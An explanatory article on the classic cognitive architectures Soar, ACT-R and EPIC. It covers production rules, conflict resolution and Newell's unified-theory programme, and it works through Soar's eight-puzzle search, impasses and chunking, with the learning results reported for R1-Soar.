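# Soar, ACT-R and EPIC: how the classic cognitive architectures represent, select and learn knowledge

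## Production rules and the idea of a cognitive architecture

Soar, ACT-R and EPIC are cognitive architectures, computer programs that provide the fixed memories and processes of an intelligent system, to which a researcher adds the knowledge for a particular task. Each has also served as a theory of the human mind. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, built Soar in the early 1980s with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom at Carnegie Mellon University. The psychologist John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, developed ACT-R, which took that name in 1993. David Kieras and David Meyer developed EPIC at the University of Michigan in the first half of the 1990s. Despite their differences, all three run on if-then rules that act on symbolic descriptions of a situation. A few such rules for doing a sum illustrate most of the important ideas.

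### Four rules that add

To add 47 and 38 in columns, the system needs a description of the problem. In these programs, the description consists of symbol structures, which are small pieces of data such as "ones column: top digit 7, bottom digit 8". Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, define a symbol token as a pattern that gives access to structures elsewhere in memory. The "7" in the column gives the system access to what it has stored about seven, such as the fact that 7 and 8 make 15, but does not contain that knowledge.

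Working memory holds the structures that describe the present situation and the current goal. At the start it contains the four digits with their places, the goal of adding, and a marker on the ones column. A production rule has conditions, which test working memory, and actions, which change it. Four rules are enough for this problem:

- *Recall*: if the current column has two digits and no sum yet, fetch the sum of the digits and put it in working memory.
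- *Add-carry*: if the current column has a sum and there is a carry mark, raise the sum by one and erase the mark.
- *Write*: if the sum is 9 or less, write it under the column, clear the sum and move one column left.
- *Split*: if the sum is 10 or more, write its last digit, clear the sum, make a carry mark and move one column left.

The system then repeats a cycle in which it matches all the rules against working memory, selects a rule whose conditions hold, and "fires" that rule by carrying out its actions.

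| Cycle | Working memory | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ones column, 7 and 8 | Recall | Recall | sum is 15 |
| 2 | ones column, sum 15 | Split | Split | writes 5, makes carry mark, moves left |
| 3 | tens column, 4 and 3, carry mark | Recall | Recall | sum is 7 |
| 4 | tens column, sum 7, carry mark | Add-carry, Write | Add-carry | sum is 8, mark gone |
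| 5 | tens column, sum 8 | Write | Write | writes 8, moves left |

The next column is empty, no rule matches, and the system stops with 85.

The four rules don't specify the order of the steps. An ordinary computer program keeps a pointer to its next instruction and must explicitly test for any circumstance that should change what it does next. In a production system, everything in working memory can affect what happens on every cycle. Newell and his co-authors call this a recognize-act cycle, in contrast to the fetch-execute cycle of a standard computer. Production systems also make it easy to add knowledge in pieces. Given 67 + 58, the four rules write 25 and stop with a carry mark left over. Adding a fifth rule ("if the current column is empty and there is a carry mark, write 1 and erase the mark") fixes this without changing the other four. However, the system must in principle compare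 every rule with working memory on every cycle, which is why the rule languages of the 1970s and 1980s came to depend on a fast matching algorithm, Rete.

Two rules match in cycle 4. If *Write* fires, the answer comes out as 75, the mistake of a child who forgets to carry. Choosing among matching rules is called conflict resolution. One old method is to choose the rule that tests more of working memory. *Add-carry* needs both a sum and a carry mark, while *Write* needs only a sum, so *Add-carry* is chosen.

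The three architectures each handle rule conflicts differently. ACT-R fires one rule per cycle and settles conflicts by utility, a number attached to each rule. *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R* (2017) describes utility as a learned priority. EPIC fires every matching rule on a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, as Kieras explains in *EPIC Lessons for the Proposed Standard Model of the Mind*, and has no conflict resolution of this kind. Where the order of actions matters, the modeler has to write it into the conditions. *Write* and *Split*, for example, would each need the extra condition that no carry mark is present.

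Soar also fires all matching rules in parallel, but its candidate actions are operators rather than rules. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes the rules as units of knowledge that contribute to a decision. Some rules propose operators, others state preferences among them, and a fixed procedure then picks an operator. In a Soar version of the sum, adding the carry and writing the digit would both be operators, and a separate rule would state that adding the carry is better.

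### Facts, skills and fixed machinery

*Recall* fetches the sum of 7 and 8 from somewhere, and the architectures differ in where. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, or knowledge of facts such as 7 + 8 = 15, from procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to act, such as starting at the right and carrying the ten. ACT-R stores the two separately. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) gives the example of 3 + 4 = 7, stored as a small structure in declarative memory that a rule must retrieve before other rules can use it. EPIC also has one permanent memory for rules and another for facts.

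For a long time, Soar had only one long-term memory, which held rules. Each fact had to be stored as a rule that supplied it, such as "if the digits are 7 and 8 and there is no sum, the sum is 15". A hundred such rules would cover every pair of digits, and Soar would remember a sum by firing the matching rule. Later versions of Soar added separate memories for general facts and for past experiences, so the systems are now more alike on this point.

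The system also divides into knowledge and architecture. The four rules and the addition facts are knowledge, and someone could replace them with rules for subtraction without changing the architecture, which consists of working memory, the cycle and the method of conflict resolution. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, express the relation as behavior = architecture × content. An architecture without content does nothing, like a computer without software.

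The distinction is hard to apply when only behavior can be observed. Suppose a child answers 75. The child may have no *Add-carry* rule, which is a gap in knowledge. Or the child may have the rule, but *Write* is sometimes selected instead, in which case the way the mind selects rules is part of the explanation. A missing rule should produce the error on every problem with a carry, and unreliable selection only now and then, so a single wrong answer is not enough to tell which is the cause.

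Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird concluded from this difficulty that an architecture that perfectly supported a person's knowledge would be invisible, since the person's goal, task and knowledge would be enough to predict behavior. The architecture becomes visible where it falls short, in limits of speed, memory errors and slips of the tongue. They suggested looking for it in responses so quick that learned methods have little time to affect them, and in regularities that appear across tasks. Their example is the power law of practice, by which the time people need for a repeated task falls as a power function of the number of trials, almost regardless of the task.

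All of this assumes that thinking is the manipulation of symbol structures. Newell and Simon (1976) claimed more generally, in their physical symbol system hypothesis, that such manipulation is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

### Newell's case for one theory

The argument for building architectures predates all three systems. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, a comment on the papers of a psychology symposium, Newell (1973) praised the experiments but asked what they would add up to. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and explored, and 24 either-or questions that drove their experiments, such as whether processing is serial or parallel and whether there is one memory store or two. He thought another thirty years of the same work might bring a hundred more phenomena and forty more questions, but he did not believe this would amount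 to a science of the mind, because the questions never seemed to be settled.

Newell had just come across a new example. When people hear a different stream of items in each ear, they find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in simultaneous pairs. In 1958, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Some hundreds of papers later, an article in *Science* offered another explanation, based on how long each item has to survive in short-term memory. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

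Newell argued that people can do the same task by different methods, and that an experimenter who does not know the method cannot interpret the data. His rule was therefore never to average over methods. One of the symposium papers, by David Klahr, illustrated the problem with measurements of how long people take to see how many dots are in a small group. At one stage of the analysis, the time rose by 66 milliseconds with each extra dot. When Klahr kept only the trials that a single subject had completed without moving the eyes, the increase dropped to 25 milliseconds per dot.

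Knowing which methods are possible requires knowing what programmers call the control structure, the part of a system that determines which operation comes next. Psychologists had mostly left it out of their models. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1968 memory model specified the memory stores with quantitative precision, but its control processes were improvised separately for each task. As a result, someone could always suggest another way the subjects might have done the task. Newell knew of only one model of human control processes, the production system.

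Newell proposed three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental task, instead of drawing flow diagrams. They could take one complex task, such as chess, and study all of it. Or they could keep their many small experiments and build a single system that takes the instructions for each one and carries them out. Soar, ACT-R and EPIC are attempts at the third remedy, though in practice researchers have usually written the rules for each task themselves.

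The number of possible control schemes is immense, and almost any method can run on any of them, so reproducing one experiment with a rule system is weak evidence for that system. Newell partly acknowledged this problem. He answered that each scheme takes different amounts of time and memory, and that a large and varied enough set of tasks would tell the schemes apart. This depends on modelers keeping the architecture the same from one task to the next. Kieras and Meyer (1995), in *An Overview of the EPIC Architecture for Cognition and Performance*, adopted that policy by looking for an explanation in the strategy for the particular task before changing the architecture. However, a flexible enough strategy could compensate for almost any misfit and so protect the architecture from refutation. Kieras and Meyer reply that they require close numerical fits to detailed timing data, and that only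 certain strategies will work when most of the timing is fixed in advance. This reply seems reasonable where such data exist, but weaker for tasks like planning or conversation.

By 1990 Newell was calling the goal a unified theory of cognition, and he titled his book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Such a theory would explain the full range of human perception, thought and action with a single set of mechanisms. Gunzelmann's 25-year retrospective, also titled *Unified Theories of Cognition*, quotes the book's slogan, "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell contrasted unified theories with microtheories, each of which explains one regularity without having to be consistent with the rest. An account of why readers stumble over "Without her contributions failed to come in" is a microtheory if it doesn't address how the same reader remembers a list or learns to type.

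The book used Soar as its worked example and applied it to quick reactions, typing, memory, learning through practice, logic puzzles, sentence comprehension and child development. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) conceded that these treatments varied in depth and adequacy. He presented Soar as an exemplar, not the only candidate, and wrote that there must be several attempts.

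### Where the three systems came from

All three architectures descend in part from Newell's work. In *SOAR*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) trace Soar back to the Logic Theorist of 1956, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, looked for operations that would reduce the difference between the current state and the goal. A series of languages for writing production systems followed, leading to the OPS family, and Soar first ran on one of these, OPS5, in mid-1982. The aim was a generally intelligent system that could work on the full range of tasks, use whatever problem-solving methods they required, and learn about every aspect of them. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird acknowledge that Soar had only partly achieved this.

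ACT-R began as a theory of memory. In 1973, Anderson and Gordon Bower published HAM (Human Associative Memory), which represented what a person knows as a network of linked propositions. ACT, in 1976, combined a network of this kind with production rules, an idea Anderson took from Newell's work. A fuller version, ACT*, followed in 1983. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, who were developing the rival architecture Soar, called it the first theory of the cognitive architecture detailed and complete enough to deserve the name. The "R" was added in 1993 and stands for "rational". ACT-R is mainly meant to model people, especially how they remember and learn, including how long they take and what mistakes they make.

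EPIC, short for Executive-Process Interactive Control, grew out of research on how people use computers. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Newell published the Model Human Processor, which describes a person as a set of perceptual, cognitive and motor processors with typical speeds. Alongside it they presented GOMS, a method that predicts how long a user will need for a routine task by breaking it into goals, operators, methods and selection rules. Kieras was rewriting analyses of this sort as production rules before EPIC. He and Meyer then built EPIC by connecting a rule-based processor to simulated eyes, ears, hands and voice, each with its own timing. They criticized earlier architectures as "disembodied" for treating the mind as if it perceived and acted on the world directly. EPIC is meant to model fast, skilled performance, especially when someone does two things at once. It had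 no learning mechanism in 1995 and still had none when Kieras described it in 2017.

The aims of Soar and ACT-R overlap. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar's primary goal is to create general AI agents and ACT-R's is to model human behavior, but each has the other's primary goal as its secondary one.

Both Soar and ACT-R also use the word "chunk", but with different meanings, which has confused many readers. Psychologists were already using it for a unit of short-term memory when Newell drew up his list in 1973. A Soar chunk is a production rule that the system has learned, while a memory chunk in ACT-R is a stored fact with named slots. In the addition example, a new rule that combined *Recall* and *Split* into one step could be a Soar chunk, and 7 + 8 = 15 would be a memory chunk.

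## How Soar solves the eight puzzle

The eight puzzle is a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one empty cell. A tile next to the empty cell can slide into it, and the aim is to reach a particular arrangement. Newell and colleagues used the puzzle as the running example in their 1987 report on Soar, with this start and goal:

```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8   4
7   5      7 6 5
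```

At first, the 6 can slide down, the 5 can slide left, or the 7 can slide right. The shortest solution has five moves and begins with the 6. Newell and colleagues gave Soar seven rules that define the puzzle. None of these rules ranks one move above another, so Soar has to work out which tile to move first.

### The board in working memory

Working memory stores everything as triples of an identifier, an attribute and a value. The identifier is an arbitrary label for an object, the attribute names a property or relation, and the value is either a constant or the identifier of another object. If C1 to C9 stand for the cells, counted from the top left, these triples place the 6 on the starting board:

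| Identifier | Attribute | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | binding | B5 | state S1 includes the pairing B5 |
| B5 | tile | T6 | B5 concerns tile T6 |
| B5 | cell | C5 | B5 puts that tile in the center cell |
| T6 | name | 6 | T6 is the tile marked 6 |
| C5 | cell | C8 | the center cell touches the bottom-middle cell |

A complete state has nine such pairings of tile and cell, because the program treats the empty cell as a ninth tile called "blank". Sliding the 6 down changes two of them, so the 6 is now paired with C8 and the blank with C5. The tiles, the cells and the links between neighboring cells don't change.

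Because the board is represented as pairings of tiles and cells, a single rule can propose every legal move on every board: if a tile is in a cell next to the blank's cell, propose an operator that moves that tile into the blank's cell. A grid of nine numbers would hold the same information, but a rule could then find the blank's neighbors only by looking at particular positions and tile numbers. On the starting board, the rule matches in three ways and proposes three operators, which Newell and colleagues call *down*, *left* and *right* after the direction in which the tile moves.

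The other six rules are just as simple. One proposes working on the eight puzzle when that is the goal. Two build the starting board and the goal board from the problem description. Another marks success when every cell of the current board matches the goal. The last two apply a move. One creates a new state with the two pairings that changed, and the other copies the seven that did not.

Together the rules define a problem space, which is a set of states plus the operators that lead from one state to another. Solving the problem means finding a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to a desired one. Half of the 362,880 possible arrangements are reachable from any start, but Soar holds only a few at a time and generates a new one by applying an operator to one it already has. Newell and colleagues proposed that all goal-directed symbolic activity has this form, a claim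 they call the Problem Space Hypothesis. On this view even column addition is a search, but the system always has enough knowledge to choose the correct next step.

### The decision cycle

Soar runs in decision cycles. Each cycle begins with an elaboration phase, in which all the rules that match working memory fire in parallel. Their additions may let more rules match, so firing continues in rounds until no rule has anything new to add. Newell and colleagues call this point quiescence, and in practice Soar reached it in fewer than ten rounds. Rules in the 1987 version could only add to working memory, so rules firing together could not undo each other's changes.

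Some of what the rules add is preferences. A preference concerns one candidate in one situation, and in 1987 it could have seven values: acceptable, reject, better, worse, best, worst and indifferent. "Better" and "worse" compare a candidate with another named candidate, while "best" and "worst" place it against all the rest. After quiescence, a fixed decision procedure that contains no knowledge of any task works through the accumulated preferences:

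1. It collects the candidates that are acceptable and not rejected.
2. It drops every candidate that another one dominates. Candidate x dominates y if x > y holds and y > x does not, where > means "better than".
3. If one candidate remains, it selects that one. If several remain and the preferences make them all indifferent to each other, it keeps the current choice if that is among them, and otherwise picks at random.
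4. In any other case it reports an impasse.

These definitions have to handle rules that fire independently of each other. One rule may mark an operator acceptable while another rejects it, so rejection has to override acceptance. Two rules may also rank the same pair of operators in opposite orders, in which case neither operator dominates and Soar has to resolve the conflict.

Soar also does not assume that two operators are equally good just because no rule has compared them. It chooses at random only when a rule has marked the choice as one that does not matter. The planning tutorial, Soar's *Part V*, tells programmers to use indifference when one operator is known to be no better than another, and says that the mere absence of an opinion should lead to planning.

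In the 1987 version, the procedure selected problem spaces and states as well as operators. On the first cycle it selects the eight-puzzle problem space, and on the second it selects the starting board, S1. On the third cycle the proposal rule creates *down*, *left* and *right*, each with an acceptable preference. No rule compares them, so Soar reaches a tie impasse.

### Trying out the three moves

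Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, which the 1987 report calls a subgoal. The substate begins with a short description of the impasse, including that it is a tie between operators and which three are tied. Soar then works on the tie the same way it works on the puzzle, by selecting and applying operators.

Newell and colleagues supplied Soar with a set of 52 general-purpose rules. When moves tie, these rules propose a problem space called "selection". It has a single kind of operator, *evaluate-object*, with one instance for each tied move. The rules mark these instances as indifferent to each other, because otherwise choosing which move to evaluate first would produce another tie, then another within that one, without end.

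Suppose Soar picks "evaluate *down*". No rule can carry out this operator directly, so nothing happens, and Soar reaches a no-change impasse. This opens a second substate below the first, in which the general rules set up the original puzzle again, with the original board, and select *down*. The trace runs as follows:

| Decision | Where | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top level | selects the eight-puzzle problem space |
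| 2 | top level | selects the starting board |
| 3 | top level | tie between *down*, *left* and *right*; first substate opens |
| 4 | first substate | selects the selection problem space |
| 5 | first substate | selects its initial state |
| 6 | first substate | selects "evaluate *down*" |
| 7 | first substate | no rule applies it; second substate opens |
| 8 | second substate | selects the eight-puzzle problem space |
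| 9 | second substate | selects the starting board |
| 10 | second substate | selects *down* |
| 11 | second substate | selects the board that results |
| 12 | first substate | selects "evaluate *left*" |

Between decisions 11 and 12, a rule scores the new board. The score is +1 if the move brought a tile into its goal cell, 0 if the tile was out of place before and after the move, and −1 if the move took a tile out of its goal cell. *Down* scores +1 because it moves the 6 into its goal cell. When the second substate closes, Soar deletes the imagined board but keeps the score, because the score belongs to an object in the first substate.

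Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way. *Left* takes the 5 out of its goal cell and *right* does the same to the 7, so both score −1. Further rules turn the scores into preferences for the original decision: *down* is better than *left*, *down* is better than *right*, and *left* and *right* are indifferent. These preferences break the tie in favor of *down*, and the first substate disappears as well. Soar selects *down* at the top level and applies it to the actual board.

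With the 6 in place, four moves are available. Sliding the 8 down or the 1 right scores 0, while moving the 4 or moving the 6 back up scores −1. The two best moves tie, so Soar treats them as indifferent and picks one at random. If it moves the 8, each of the next three boards offers exactly one move worth +1, and Soar finishes in the minimum of five moves. If it moves the 1, it starts rotating the same three tiles in the other direction, which takes eight moves instead of four unless Soar turns back. Both moves get the same score because the score counts only whether a tile is in its place.

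Newell and colleagues also ran the puzzle with two extra rules. One gives a worst preference to the move that would undo the previous one, and the other gives a best preference to any move that brings a tile into its goal cell. With these rules, Soar selects *down* on the third decision cycle without an impasse. On the next board, the rules exclude moving the 6 back up but do not favor any of the other three moves, so Soar reaches a tie. Soar therefore searches less, and only when its rules do not settle the choice.

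### Hill climbing without a hill-climbing program

At each step, Soar scores every neighboring board and moves to the best one, a method known as steepest-ascent hill climbing. Programmers normally write this as a loop, but none of Soar's rules contains one. The puzzle-specific knowledge is a way to score boards and the principle that a move to a better board is a better move. The architecture makes Soar choose between operators and halt when the choice is unclear.

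Hill climbing is one of the "weak methods" of AI, general techniques that need little knowledge of the task. Newell and colleagues found that other weak methods appeared when they gave Soar other bits of knowledge:

| What Soar has rules for | Method that appears |
|---|---|
| recognizing the goal, but not scoring other states | depth-first search |
| scoring states and preferring moves to better ones | steepest-ascent hill climbing |
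| preferring operators that reduce the difference from the goal | means-ends analysis |
| the fact that an opponent makes every other move | minimax |
| minimax with a depth limit, plus skipping lines that cannot beat moves already examined | alpha-beta search |
| seeking a state in which an operator that does not fit now would apply | operator subgoaling |

The control knowledge added to produce a method is usually one rule, or a few rules that work independently. For look-ahead to a limited depth, for example, one rule handles the evaluations and another enforces the limit, and Soar behaves sensibly, though differently, with either or both. A method can also come from the structure of the task. If a problem space has a single operator that generates possible solutions, Soar does generate-and-test with no added control knowledge.

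Hill climbing is only partly emergent here, because much of it was already in the rules. The general rules include trying out a tied move, which is a one-step look-ahead, and someone had to write the rules that turn scores into preferences. Still, nobody wrote the method as a whole, or a procedure for deciding when to use it. The practical benefit is that Soar can behave like one method in one part of a task and like another elsewhere, depending on what it has rules for at that point, whereas a system with a library of methods must pick one before it starts.

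The result also has limits. Newell and colleagues list about thirty weak methods that they produced in Soar, mostly in its first two versions, but they had tried a few of them, such as analogy, on only one task. They attribute the success partly to the nature of weak methods, which use little knowledge and all build on search through a space of states. For a specialized algorithm with many coordinated steps, getting from knowledge to behavior would require something like writing a program, and there is no reason to expect the steps to emerge from isolated rules.

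### The same puzzle in current Soar

The Soar project still distributes an eight-puzzle agent, *8-Puzzle*, which Laird wrote for Soar versions 8 and 9. It solves the puzzle by look-ahead with a simple evaluation function, much as Soar did in 1987, but the underlying mechanisms have changed in several ways.

In version 9.6, which Laird describes, the decision procedure selects only operators. It does not choose a problem space, because the conditions of the rules that propose operators already determine which operators Soar considers. It no longer chooses states either. There is one top state, and Soar adds a substate when it reaches an impasse. The 1987 version created a new state for each move, but the selected operator now changes the current state directly. A modern eight-puzzle program can therefore delete two old pairings and add two new ones without copying the other seven.

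Look-ahead has become a little harder as a result, because an imagined move would alter the real board if the imagined and real boards shared the same objects. Soar's planning tutorial shows this with a puzzle about measuring water in jugs. If the substate only links to the original jug, imagining that the jug is full fills the original too. The general rules therefore copy the state into the substate first, and the programmer has to specify how deep the copy must go.

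The effects of rules also last for different lengths of time. A proposal or preference lasts only while the rule that made it matches. In Laird's example, a rule proposes that a robot drive forward when nothing blocks its path. When an obstacle comes within range, the rule stops matching and the proposal disappears. Changes made by applying an operator persist after the rule stops matching. Otherwise a tile's move would be undone immediately, because sliding the tile makes the conditions for sliding it false.

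Laird describes three types of impasse, one for each kind of missing knowledge:

- *State no-change*: no rule proposes an operator.
- *Operator tie or conflict*: rules propose several operators, but the preferences are incomplete or contradictory.
- *Operator no-change*: Soar has selected an operator, but the same one remains selected on the next cycle, usually because the rules for applying it are missing or because an action in the world is still under way.

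The detailed Soar manual separates conflict impasses from ties and adds a constraint-failure impasse, which occurs when rules require two different operators, or require and prohibit the same one. "Require" and "prohibit" are newer preferences, stronger than "best" and "reject" respectively. The 1987 rejection impasse, in which rules have rejected every option, is now classed as a state no-change impasse.

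### Separate rules for proposing, evaluating and applying

The three types of impasse correspond to how Soar divides knowledge about an operator. Proposal rules determine when it is possible, evaluation rules when it is a good idea, and application rules what it does. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, contrast this with a traditional production system, in which each rule is itself an action and its conditions must express when that action is possible and perhaps also when it is desirable. Soar's rules instead retrieve knowledge from memory, and they can all fire together because retrieving one piece of knowledge does not prevent retrieving another.

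Soar makes it easier to add knowledge about choices because each piece of advice is a separate rule that adds a preference, and the decision procedure combines the preferences. In a system that fires one rule per cycle, a programmer could stop the system from undoing its last move by adding a condition to the rule that slides tiles, or by writing a more specific rule and relying on conflict resolution to favor it. The advice to put tiles in their goal cells would need another similar change, and the programmer would have to work out what happens when both apply. ACT-R uses the learned utilities of its rules to choose between them.

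A system that always picks a winning rule, for instance the most specific one, gets no signal when its knowledge is too weak to justify the choice. Soar reaches an impasse when its knowledge does not settle which operator to choose, and the type of impasse indicates what is missing. Soar's rules for applying an operator are separate from the reasons for choosing it, so they can also run on an imagined board to try a move that Soar may well reject.

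A production system that fires one rule per cycle could also deliberate, by writing its candidate moves into working memory, comparing them with further rules and then acting on the result. Soar's deliberation therefore doesn't show that it can compute things other production systems can't. But the other system would have to deliberate one rule at a time, and someone would have to write the deliberation into its rules for each task or design a general scheme for it, whereas Soar's architecture includes such a scheme.

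Deliberation in Soar also takes time. Going by the trace above, choosing the first move takes about twenty decisions, compared with one when a rule already prefers *down*. Laird notes that an agent short of time can monitor how long it has spent in a substate and settle for a poorer choice, even a random one. A change in the world can also end deliberation early. If a robot is deliberating over which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, the proposals for the missing blocks disappear, which removes the tie, and Soar drops the substate and acts.

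### Operators that need their own problem space

Two rules can slide a tile, but an operator such as *fetch* is too complicated to apply this way. A robot that selects it reaches an operator no-change impasse, just as the puzzle program did with "evaluate *down*". In the substate, other rules propose smaller operators, such as remembering the present location, finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Some of these lead to substates of their own, and this continues until the operators are simple enough for rules to turn them into motor commands.

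Many AI planners also break tasks into subtasks, but they usually follow a stored outline. Soar has no such outline, and its subtasks depend on which rules match at the time. The robot might therefore skip searching for an object it can already see, and it can plan or consult its memory at any point.

Newell and colleagues tested the approach on a much larger problem than the eight puzzle by partially reconstructing R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how the parts of its VAX and PDP-11 computers should fit together. R1 had about 3,300 rules and a fixed hierarchy of some 321 subtasks, and did very little search. The reconstruction, R1-Soar, worked in problem spaces modeled on parts of the physical job, such as configuring a cabinet, a box or a module. An extended version, which covered about a quarter of what R1 did, had 34 operators. Rules could carry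 out 26 of them directly, and the other eight needed their own problem spaces.

On one small configuration task, an earlier version of R1-Soar with 232 rules and no specific advice about which operators to prefer took 1,731 decision cycles. Adding two rules of such advice reduced this to 243, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. This was a large gain from ten handwritten rules, but it was measured on only one task, and R1-Soar covered too little of R1 for a direct comparison with R1's 3,300 rules. Soar can also create rules like these itself through chunking. Each time a substate produces a result, Soar can store it as a new rule that prevents the same impasse from arising again.

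## How Soar learns new rules

Chunking turns the reasoning done in a substate into a rule, a Soar chunk, that supplies the same result directly. Soar creates a substate only when it doesn't know enough to proceed, so each substate that produces a result gives it a chance to learn something it lacked.

In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) compared chunking with two other ways of building a general learner. A system could have several learning mechanisms, like ACT*, the forerunner of ACT-R, which had six, or it could treat its own improvement as a problem and reason about how to solve it. Chunking is simpler than either because it only records what happened during problem solving. They conceded that it might not be able to learn from many kinds of knowledge, improve every part of the system, or carry what it learned into new situations. Even so, in 1987 Newell and colleagues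 included chunking, as the general learning mechanism, among the eleven hypotheses behind Soar.

### From a substate to a rule

While Soar works in a substate, it records each rule firing that adds something to working memory. The record contains the elements that the rule's conditions matched and the elements that the rule created. When the substate has done its work, Soar builds a rule from these records:

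1. The result becomes the action of the new rule. A result is anything created in the substate that belongs to an object outside it, such as a preference for one of the tied operators.
2. Soar finds the firing that created the result and looks at what its conditions matched. Elements that existed before the substate become conditions of the new rule.
3. Elements that were new in the substate cannot be conditions, because they will not exist next time. Soar goes back to the firings that created them and repeats step 2, until it has reached elements from before the substate on every path.
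4. Soar replaces each identifier with a variable. The same identifier always gets the same variable, and different identifiers get different variables, which must match different objects. Constants stay as they are.

The last step is necessary because Soar makes a new identifier for every new object, so a rule that tested for the state S1 would never match again.

If a substate produces several unrelated results, Soar builds a separate rule for each. These rules have fewer conditions than one combined rule would, so they apply more widely. Because Soar works backward from the result to find a rule's conditions, it also leaves out dead ends. An earlier version turned everything that any rule in the substate had matched into conditions, so searches that led nowhere made its rules too specific.

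Newell and colleagues illustrated the method with the eight-puzzle move *down*, which slides the 6 into the empty cell below it. The result of the second substate is the score of +1, because the score belongs to an object in the first. Tracing back from the score leads to these elements:

| Element | Where it came from | What Soar does with it |
|---|---|---|
| the imagined board has tile T6 in the bottom-middle cell | the substate | traces it back to the rule that made the move |
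| the actual board has T6 in the center cell | before the substate | makes it a condition |
| the actual board has the blank in the bottom-middle cell | before the substate | makes it a condition |
| the center and bottom-middle cells touch | before the substate | makes it a condition |
| the goal board has T6 in the bottom-middle cell | before the substate | makes it a condition |

After Soar has put in the variables, the rule gives a score of 1 when Soar is evaluating an eight-puzzle move that slides a tile into the cell it occupies on the goal board. The rule does not include the tile's number, because no rule in the substate tested it. Its conditions require only that the tile next to the blank and the tile in that cell of the goal board be the same object, so the rule works for any tile, in any part of the board, and for other goal arrangements.

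This chunk lets Soar skip only the second substate, since Soar still reaches a tie and has to evaluate each move. But the first substate also produces results, the preferences that break the tie. From these, Soar builds rules that create preferences by comparing the current board with the goal board. With those rules, it can select *down* without an impasse.

What Soar learns depends on the kind of impasse. According to Laird, ties between operators lead to rules for evaluating them, a selected operator that no rule can carry out leads to rules for applying it, and a state with no proposed operators leads to rules for proposing some. Soar also learns from failure. Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, describe runs of the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. After a move that broke this condition, Soar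 learned not to repeat the move. In another program, a person could advise Soar on which step to take in solving an equation. Soar first checked that the advice worked, and it learned a rule from that check.

### What learning saved

Newell and colleagues counted the boards that Soar examined while solving an eight puzzle by look-ahead, with chunking on or off:

| Condition | Boards examined |
|---|---|
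| no learning | 20 |
| first attempt with learning on | 15 |
| same puzzle again, after learning | 10 |
| no learning during the run, but earlier practice on a different puzzle | 16 |

The drop from 20 to 15 happened within a single attempt, because Soar used rules from the early moves to evaluate later ones. On the rerun, its learned rules selected every move, so the 10 boards were just those on its path. In the run with 16 boards, the practice puzzle had a different start and goal from the test and shared no intermediate boards with it. Some of what Soar learned in practice must therefore have been general, although this is only one pair of puzzles.

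Chunking also preserves the faults of the reasoning it records. The eight-puzzle score can rate a good move and a poor one equally, and chunks based on it have the same defect. They let Soar make the same choice faster.

Newell and colleagues also turned learning on in R1-Soar, using the small configuration task on which they had tested handwritten preference rules:

| Handwritten preference rules | Cycles without learning | Cycles while learning | Rules learned | Cycles on a rerun |
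|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

Chunking works on any task that Soar performs, so nobody had to adapt Soar or R1-Soar for it. Learning also helped the version that already had all ten handwritten rules. On the first attempt, however, the version without handwritten rules still needed more than three times as many cycles as the version with all ten and no learning. It learned 59 rules, compared with the ten a person had written, because chunks are more specific than the rules people write.

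The task requires 7 steps when Soar never has to deliberate. Every row shows 7 because by then Soar had already solved this exact problem. A program that stored the finished configuration and looked it up would show a similar gain.

### Transfer and stored answers

A later experiment makes it possible to separate the two effects. Newell and colleagues gave the extended version of R1-Soar 15 typical orders and ran through the whole set five times. Learning was off in the first, third and fifth passes and on in the second and fourth, and the learned rules accumulated throughout. Soar learned only in substates that had not opened further substates of their own, an option called bottom-up chunking. These are the added decision cycles for all 15 orders:

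| Pass | Learning | Total decision cycles | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 1,583 | 314 |
| 2 | on | 1,361 | 397 |
| 3 | off | 812 | 397 |
| 4 | on | 812 | 444 |
| 5 | off | 261 | 444 |

In the second pass Soar was learning from each order for the first time, so any saving had to come from rules it had learned earlier in the same order or from previous orders. The saving was 14%, and Newell and colleagues attribute most of it to rules learned within the same order. Rules from previous orders helped little, and one that was too general sometimes sent Soar down a wrong path from which it had to recover. On two of the orders the new rules saved nothing.

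The large drops came in the third and fifth passes, when Soar processed orders for which it had already stored results. By the end it had saved 84% of the original work, and 11 of the 15 orders took the minimum of nine cycles. In the fourth pass, Soar learned 47 more rules without saving any cycles on any order. Those rules summarized larger stretches of work and were useful only when the identical order came back.

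Steier and colleagues report a similar pattern for Cypress-Soar, a program that designed sorting algorithms. Learning reduced the number of decision cycles by almost 70% within one design, and by 90 to 97% when Soar designed the same algorithm again. Designing one algorithm first reduced the work on a different one by at most 20%. Part of this saving came from handling lists of length zero or one, a step that all the algorithms share.

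Chunking did produce transfer on these tasks, but much less than the most impressive figures suggest. Stored results are still valuable for a system that sees the same problems repeatedly. The weak transfer in R1-Soar was also partly accidental, because many of its original rules tested for particular numbers where they could have compared two values, and the learned rules kept those tests.

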